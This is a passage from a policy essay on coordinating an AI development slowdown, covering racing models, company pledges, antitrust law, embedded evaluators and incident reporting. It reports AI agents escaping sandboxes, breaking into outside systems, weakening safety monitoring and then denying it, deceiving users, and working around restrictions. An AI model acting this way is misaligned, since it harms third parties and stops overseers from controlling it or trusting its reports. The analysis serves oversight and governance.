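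The Cold War offers some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty while CoCom was operating, and the INF Treaty only months after the Toshiba affair became public. But those treaties limited particular weapons, whereas a pacing agreement would limit computing power, which the chip coalition already tries to deny China. Beijing could more easily see such an agreement as a continuation of that policy.

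The argument that the coalition hinders an agreement starts with that suspicion. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing still agreed to the AI incident channel in September. But if Congress writes an 18-month ban into law, the president could not offer Blackwell chips in return for restraint during that time. Allies also complicate such a trade. If a deal with Beijing gave Nvidia back its Chinese customers while ASML was still shut out, the Netherlands would have good reason to leave the coalition.

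The controls may also make China's computing power harder to inspect by pushing it to make more of its own chips. Suppose inspectors can account for 90% of the chips China imports or rents abroad, but only 30% of those it makes itself. With 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, 22 are unaccounted for. If controls reduce the foreign chips to 20 and lead China to make 50 of its own, the total falls from 100 to 70, but the number unaccounted for, which China could use in secret, rises to 37.

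The risk grows with China's chip industry. While Chinese factories make few advanced chips, export controls can reduce China's total supply without adding much to the part hidden from inspectors, so the controls are more useful to an agreement the two countries reach soon. If negotiations take many years, inspectors would increasingly need access to Chinese chip factories, and Beijing would have little reason to open them to governments still trying to keep equipment from those factories.

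## Getting rival companies to slow down together

Export controls slow China's AI companies but not American ones, which would have to slow down voluntarily. Fudenberg and Koh examine when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### When pacing pays for both companies

In the model, two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means staying level with safety research. A company developing at full speed raises its own profits by α a year and lowers its rival's by β.

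Profits grow by α − β a year if both companies race, but only by *g*(α − β) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to yearly growth, and both companies are better off pacing if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is higher than that. With *g* at one half and α − β at 4%, the threshold is 2% a year. If the risk rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant risk that would do the same damage to profits.

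A second threshold determines whether racing can also be an equilibrium. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth, which is 5% a year if α is 10%. Between 2% and 5%, the companies may end up pacing or racing, depending on what each expects of the other, as in the stag hunt. Above 5%, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

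These results assume that each company sees the other's progress immediately, but companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay during which a company can race unseen and build a lead it keeps after its rival finds out. The table applies their formulas to the example, with β at 6%, a constant risk and future profits discounted by 10% a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | What the companies can sustain if progress is visible | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
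| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Racing only | None |
| 2.1% | Racing or pacing | 5 months |
| 3% | Racing or pacing | 4.8 years |
| 6% | Pacing, but not all-out racing | No limit |

The delays in the table look long because profits in the example grow slowly. If everything happened ten times as fast, so that a joint race raised profits by 40% a year, pacing would hold only if the risk were at least 20% a year. At a risk of 30% a year, it would hold only if the delay were less than six months.

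Companies also have to start slowing down before their models get too far ahead of safety research, because the models they already have remain dangerous while they wait. At a risk of 3% in the slow example, two evenly matched companies would stop for up to about 2.6 years to let safety research catch up, but they would race if it needed longer. In the fast example, they would wait only about three months.

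Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth to stay level with it. Raising *g* from one half to three quarters halves both thresholds, to 1% and 2.5%. More patient companies are also at least as willing to pace as less patient ones. The model probably somewhat overstates how reckless companies are, since it has them count only their own lost profits and not the harm to others. But it includes only two companies, and a third could disrupt an arrangement that suited the other two.

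### Pledges from 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, but none of them promised to slow down.

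*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public, so a zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise. But rivals could not tell whether the company had kept its promise, so they had little reason to do the same.

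At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), made commitments that went further. They promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is a promise to stop, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it.

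Vague wording also makes violations hard to establish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it had kept them. In a repeated game, rivals can punish only what they recognise as cheating, so a promise does little to deter cheating if each side can plausibly claim to have kept it.

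Several companies also reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed this if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without such safeguards. A similar clause that OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it relax its requirements after another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly.

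Some safety pledges let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does, much as the 1936 naval treaty let members exceed its limits if an outsider did. This makes a pledge less risky to give, but it also means that one company's departure can release all the others. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance per year of relaxing their safeguards for reasons of their own. If every pledge lapses when one company relaxes, the chance that the pledges are still in force is 59% after one year and 35% after two.

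A conditional promise can also help companies start slowing down. If each announced that it would slow down once the others had committed to do so, none would risk being the only one to hold back. In a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down as long as the others do, that could be enough to get them all to do it. The usual clauses don't do this, because they only specify when a company may stop being careful.

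Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 went further than most, because it committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), the company would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous research on its own if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. The new policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

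The reasoning fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may wait for its rival but a follower always races. But Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant. The promise now applies mainly when Anthropic would lose little by keeping it.

Critics objected that the company had abandoned its most important commitment just as it was becoming relevant. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. The decision also makes Anthropic's later promises less credible, because the company could rewrite its policy again. But Anthropic announced the change openly, so its rivals knew its policy had changed.

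### The campaign to pace the frontier

Five months later, employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The statement showed that people at several rival companies saw the same problem, but they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

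On 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which he said every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them. He had thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

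His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

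Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. The second step would create a coalition of companies, which Amodei could not do alone.

Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him the same day. Altman made the most specific promise. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of work OpenAI does alone, but not of an agreement with its competitors.

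President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day, so the companies lacked the government support that the second step needed. They also faced a lawsuit within a week.

### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying users across the United States. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the endorsements of 12 September and the employees' statement in July.

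The plaintiffs want to stop rivals from agreeing privately to show restraint. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

To win, the plaintiffs would have to show an agreement. American courts generally allow companies to copy one another's public behaviour, so four executives praising the same essay may not be enough. But a formal offer to slow down if the others do would be much stronger evidence, and it is also the promise most likely to start a joint slowdown.

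A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court replied that antitrust law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. A court could treat a temporary limit on a dangerous product differently, but companies can't be sure that it would.

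Government encouragement does not make an agreement between rival companies legal. In 1940, oil companies accused of a scheme to raise petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because only Congress could grant them immunity. Congress has since created one possible route through the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence and supervises. A president's signature on a voluntary accord does not meet those conditions.

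Huamani notes that Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, where he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. Without that help, company lawyers have good reason to keep executives from discussing how fast each company should go.

### Cartel or safety measure

The lawsuit is one version of the broader charge that a slowdown would mainly benefit the companies that proposed it. A slowdown agreement resembles a cartel, whose members also accept limits and praise restraint. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge critics such as Ben Horowitz and Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention could protect established companies and their profits.

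The model can't be used to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, because its assumptions rule out the motive for a cartel. It assumes that α is greater than β, so that profits grow when both companies advance together, and that development costs nothing. If β were greater than α, each company's progress would hurt its rival more than it helped the company, and both would earn more by slowing down even if AI were perfectly safe. The same could be true if a slowdown saved them billions on training. An outsider who sees two companies slowing down can't tell from that alone whether they are doing it for safety or for profit.

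A past agreement shows why the suspicion is reasonable. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Their collusion slowed a safety technology that competition would have improved. The plaintiffs similarly argue that competition encourages AI companies to act responsibly and make genuine progress.

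Customers can choose a safer car, but they can't protect themselves from a disaster caused by somebody else's AI. Competition does not reward enough caution, because a company that skips safety work can win customers while most of the danger falls on other people. The details of an agreement can also show its purpose. A cartel has no reason to lift its limits when a model proves safe, whereas Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to make their models safe. An agreement that left prices alone, spent the savings on safety research and let newcomers catch up would look less like a cartel.

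Even an agreement made in good faith could accidentally protect incumbents. If evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half. Applying the rules only above a certain amount of computing power would spare the start-up but could miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A legislature is better placed to make that choice than the start-up's competitors are.

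### The White House accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and after release, and keep it from hacking other systems.
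2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord is voluntary for now and does not limit the speed of development, though it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

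The layers would still help if companies took them seriously. The third could give rivals some of the information they need to slow down together, if auditors reported how fast a company was developing as well as whether its controls worked. But part of the accord repeats an earlier commitment, since companies had already promised outside testing in 2023. The internal layers also depend on executives listening. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report from the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed their own staff's safety concerns some months before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers.

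The signatories disagreed about the accord's significance. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. On the same day, OpenAI announced a personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more independent.

In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also go well beyond the accord by capping how fast AI improves itself and slowing progress at the frontier more generally. It could solve the antitrust problem too, because companies that obey a legal limit don't need to agree on one among themselves.

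Until such a law exists, Amodei relies partly on what he calls a Race to the Top, in which good practices spread because they attract talent. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often take an interest in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence that practices spread this way. But companies also copied Anthropic in leaving themselves a way out, and a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by slowing down. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival paces scores 4 by racing and 3 by pacing, so a good reputation would have to be worth at least 1 to make up the difference.

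### What the companies did

Some of the companies' actions since September have been costly, but they also kept releasing more capable models.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Effect on speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September | OpenAI stops training its strongest model for a time | Slows development |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Delays a release |
| October | Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | None directly, but makes checks possible |
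| October | Meta releases Muse Wonder | None |
| November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next training run by at least six weeks | Slows development |

OpenAI paused its training after its agents misbehaved. On 26 September, Fortune reported that the company was pausing for a second time because agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment. A company might pause training to protect itself from lawsuits, whatever its rivals were doing. So the pauses show that OpenAI will accept a delay to fix a specific failure, but not that it would hold back a model that seemed to work well.

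The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI would have had trouble selling a model that deceived its users and exceeded its instructions. It released the next version in November, so customers waited only weeks.

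Holding back a release can make it harder for rival companies to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, their ability to do so depends on how long each company can develop in secret. A company that keeps training while it delays its releases widens the gap between what it has and what its rivals can see. If a safety review adds three months between finishing a model and releasing it, rivals learn of a breakthrough three months later. Reviews are still worthwhile, but companies would need to disclose what they have built before they release it.

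Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run comes closer to pacing because it affects development itself, but it is short. If safety research moves at half the speed of a company that is racing, that company would have to stop for about 26 weeks a year to stay level with it, which is more than four times as long as the delay. Anthropic also didn't promise to repeat the delay, and no competitor promised to match it.

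### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's most useful contribution to a joint slowdown may be the access it gives independent evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

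The arrangement soon ran into the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control, where inspections that check compliance also reveal secrets. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

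The redactions matter less for a pacing agreement than for public debate. A rival needs to know whether Anthropic is racing, and an evaluator the rival trusts could tell it without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. But according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who can't see it can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

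Rivals would also have to trust METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that they shouldn't, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

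The criticism that the evaluators lack authority is strongest if their job is to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, which they can't do. Under a pacing agreement, they only have to notice that a company has sped up and tell the others before its lead becomes too large. An evaluator that the company can expel is still useful if the expulsion is public, because rivals could treat it as a warning, much as governments did when North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors.

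The criticism about independence is harder to answer. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may struggle to meet that standard because it has worked with Anthropic since 2025 to sell Claude to businesses. The problem would be smaller if all the companies paid into a fund and a public body chose the evaluators. Every company would then also have the same evaluators, so each could trust the reports on its rivals as much as the reports on itself.

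So far, the evaluators help OpenAI learn whether Anthropic is racing, but they don't show Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. Evaluators' access at one company can make that company's promise more credible, but slowing down together requires similar access at all of them.

### How the effort does on the five checks

The campaign does not yet fully pass any of the five checks, but it is furthest along on detection. In the fast-growing example, pacing would almost hold even if a company could race in secret for six months. METR reported much faster than that, publishing its assessment of October's work on 5 November. If every frontier company let in evaluators who reported as quickly on the pace of development, companies would be much less tempted to race in secret.

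It is uncertain whether companies benefit from restraint, because that depends on how large their executives think the risk is. In its stock market prospectus, as Basu describes it, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The possible harm and the possible gain are therefore both large. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions" may help by easing some of the pressure on the company to grow quickly. But OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who expect growth too.

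The four companies whose leaders endorsed a slowdown would be a good start for an agreement. Meta signed the accord, but Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse a slowdown, and Chinese developers did neither. Meta and the Chinese developers would each gain ground on companies that slowed down. Amodei's position allows American companies to slow only as far as their lead over China permits, so a fast outsider would end the agreement even if every member kept its word.

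The companies have also not discussed terms in public, and a leader and a follower would want different ones. If one company is four months ahead of another, a cap on model capability would let the follower catch up in four months, while equal limits on the rate of progress would preserve the gap. Amodei promises that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage", which suggests limits on the rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, however, the leader lets the follower catch up before they advance together. A leader that insisted on keeping its lead would be asking its rivals to accept second place, the same demand that makes a freeze unattractive to China.

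The effort to slow down together is weakest at holding companies to their promises when circumstances change. When competition increased, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, and no company has agreed to pay a penalty for dropping its current promises. Companies could write such penalties into a contract. For instance, each could deposit $1 billion and lose it if evaluators found it racing. Because this would clearly be an agreement among competitors to limit development, they would need the government to protect them from antitrust action before they could sign it.

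## Getting rivals to report failures to one another

A company that reports a failure helps its rivals, which can check their own models for the same flaw. But the reporting company risks embarrassment, lawsuits and the exposure of its methods.

A company that is alone in reporting its failures may look worse than its rivals, but it loses little ground to them, unlike a company that slows down alone. Reports are useful even when only some companies make them. But outsiders may not know there was anything to report.

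Airlines faced the same problem in the 1970s. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The American aviation regulator invited pilots to report their mistakes, but they were reluctant to confess to an agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

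### When silence gives a company away

Suppose each AI company has a safety record scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and customers judge a company by what they believe its score is. A company can publish its score or stay silent, but can't fake it.

If customers know that every company has a record, they might at first assume that a silent company has an average score of 50 out of 100. Every company above 50 then publishes its record. The companies still silent now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

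Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that companies can stay silent if the audience can't tell whether they have anything to publish. Suppose a quarter of the companies kept no logs. Companies that score below 33 can hide among them. Half of the silent companies then have no record and would average 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average 17. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they estimate every silent company's score at 33, the average of both groups, and a company with a lower score would only hurt itself by publishing.

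| Companies that have a record | Scores that companies hide | Companies that stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Below 41 | 71% |
| 75% | Below 33 | 50% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 32% |
| 99% | Below 9 | 10% |

Requiring companies to keep logs reduces silence more than appealing to their candour does. If 75% of companies have a record and half of those always publish it on principle, silence looks less suspicious, so the other half hide any score below 39 instead of 33. The share of companies that stay silent therefore falls only from 50% to 40%. It would fall to 10% if 99% of companies had to keep records.

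Independent access, like the access Anthropic gives its embedded evaluators, has a similar effect to a duty to keep logs. If outsiders know that an evaluator has seen a company's logs, they can no longer take the company's silence to mean that it has no logs. A duty to keep logs also stops a company from avoiding bad news by not looking for it.

Companies that keep logs may still stay silent if publishing them does enough harm, such as creating legal risk or revealing methods. Robert Verrecchia added this harm to the theory of disclosure in 1983. Suppose every company has a record, scores are spread evenly from 0 upward, and publishing takes away the equivalent of 10 points. Companies that score below 20 then stay silent. A company that scores 20 gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 10, and customers already put silent companies at 10, the average of those below 20.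 Halving the harm would halve the cutoff, which is the reason for protecting people who report, as aviation does.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune. Few companies volunteer that much bad news, and OpenAI did so while facing a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. But the attack had already revealed that OpenAI had misbehaving agents and logs of what they did, so silence about other cases would have looked suspicious. Because most of the cases dated from May or June, other developers went months without a warning they could have used.

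One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government heard about it only in September, Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". With an earlier warning, Australia could have checked what the agent had accessed and closed the security gap sooner.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to investigate its source. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

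The Philadelphia case comes close to Dye's version of the problem, because the best evidence was in Anthropic's own logs. It also shows that candour has limits, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A shorter reporting deadline would help much less than faster detection. Suppose a company takes 50 days to notice an incident. The victim would hear by day 65 with a 15-day deadline and by day 53 with a three-day deadline. If the company reviewed its logs every week, the victim would hear by day 22 even with the 15-day deadline.

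### Two states' deadlines

California and New York both require large AI developers to report what they call critical safety incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

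Both deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. A company that seldom checks its logs could therefore report very late and still comply.

California's definition is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model or theft of its weights if someone is injured or killed as a result. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false police tip meets none of these conditions, and the Medicare breach probably doesn't either. A case that OpenAI described on 20 October fits better, because an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. But OpenAI could argue that even this did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

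The reports go to the state of California, which keeps them confidential and will publish an anonymised summary once a year from 2027. A rival could therefore wait many months for a warning and still not learn which kind of model had failed. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but someone still has to pass the useful parts on to rivals quickly, as NASA does for airlines.

### Sharing within a closed group

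The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets companies warn one another in private. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about:

- flaws that someone could exploit, such as a way around a model's safeguards
- threats, including attempts to break into or manipulate frontier systems
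- model capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale

The agreement concerns public safety and national security, so companies have a reason to talk that doesn't involve prices or release dates. Keeping the information among members makes sharing it less embarrassing, but those members include the competitors from whom a company most wants to hide its methods. A company can describe an attack on its model without revealing how it trained the model or why its defences failed.

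An agent that breaks into a website during a test doesn't fit neatly into any of the agreement's categories. Outsiders can't tell how often members report or how much they leave out, so a member that shares nothing risks little public criticism. The six companies did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so those developers would miss warnings about flaws that their own models might have.

Governments share information through a network of AI institutes, launched in November 2024 by ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The institutes mainly exchange methods for testing models. In 2025 they ran joint tests of whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. The American and British institutes have also tested some companies' models together before release. They published summaries of the results but withheld company secrets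 and details that could help someone misuse the models.

The network is better suited to assessing what a model could do than to sharing reports of recent incidents. Its members have not promised to report incidents to one another, and China is not a member, so a warning from Washington to Beijing would have to go through another channel.

### The US–China incident channel

Governments have another reason to report failures, because a rival may mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose a country finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid and, before considering whether it was warned, puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. Suppose also that the foreign government would give early warning of 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, since a warning would spoil the attack. If a warning arrived before the country found the agent, the chance that the intrusion was an attack would fall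 to about 5%. If none arrived, it would rise to about 61%. Calling the intrusion an accident after the country had found it would do little good, because an attacker would say the same.

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a proposal for a US-China alert system on 20 September 2026, after meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. The system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent didn't explain how it would work. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China denied the accusation.

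The two governments also held their first dialogue on AI that month, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade keeps senior officials involved, but a trade dispute could interrupt the talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

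When the United States and China announced the incident channel after their leaders met in Washington, they also promised another round of the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as saying it would take place "by November 2026" and China as saying "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said participants in the dialogue would meet in Shenzhen, share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

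Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

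It is unclear whether the November round took place. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting mentions neither the round nor the channel. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent lists an understanding about military AI among the trip's main achievements but doesn't mention the round. Officials may have met without announcing it. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

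Experts whom Lim and Kok interviewed disagreed about how much the channel could do. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought it could work without strategic trust, because the two countries share vulnerabilities. He suggested naming contacts in advance, agreeing on how to classify incidents and setting emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two governments would use the channel effectively and said it lacked a role for private companies.

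Past crises give some support to Harjani's doubt. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In both cases the injured party didn't want to talk, so an AI channel should at least let one government leave a written warning that the other can read without agreeing to talk.

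### A hotline and a duty to notify

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. It did not oblige either side to report anything, but either could use it to explain a move the other might misread. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Middle East war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

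The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident goes further by making notification a duty. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later. If an accident may spread significant radiation to another country, the state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. That state must also supply facts such as the time, place and nature of the accident. The United States and China are both parties.

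The duty to report an accident is easiest to enforce when others can detect the accident and trace it to its source. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but no state reported an accident under the convention. Russia was able to deny responsibility because the source remained uncertain.

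The US–China channel, as the two governments have described it, is closer to the hotline than to the nuclear convention. To make it more like the convention, they would have to agree on what counts as an incident and set a deadline for reporting one. AI failures would also be harder to trace than radiation. An agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave traces, but these don't always identify who ran it, and a failure inside a company's test environment may leave traces only in the company's logs.

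A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, so it depends on companies to report them. California may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to, and its definition of an incident would leave out many break-ins that a foreign government would want to hear about. A company could therefore obey California's law without giving Washington anything to pass on to Beijing. Washington would need to require companies to keep logs, review them promptly and report any incident that reaches a foreign system, even if no one was hurt.

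## Bringing militaries inside an agreement

A government that wants to limit AI by agreement has to persuade its own armed forces as well as its rival. A defence ministry may value military AI more than the head of government does, and may be able to block a deal or quietly ignore it. The examples so far have mostly left out this internal conflict by treating each state as one player with one set of payoffs.

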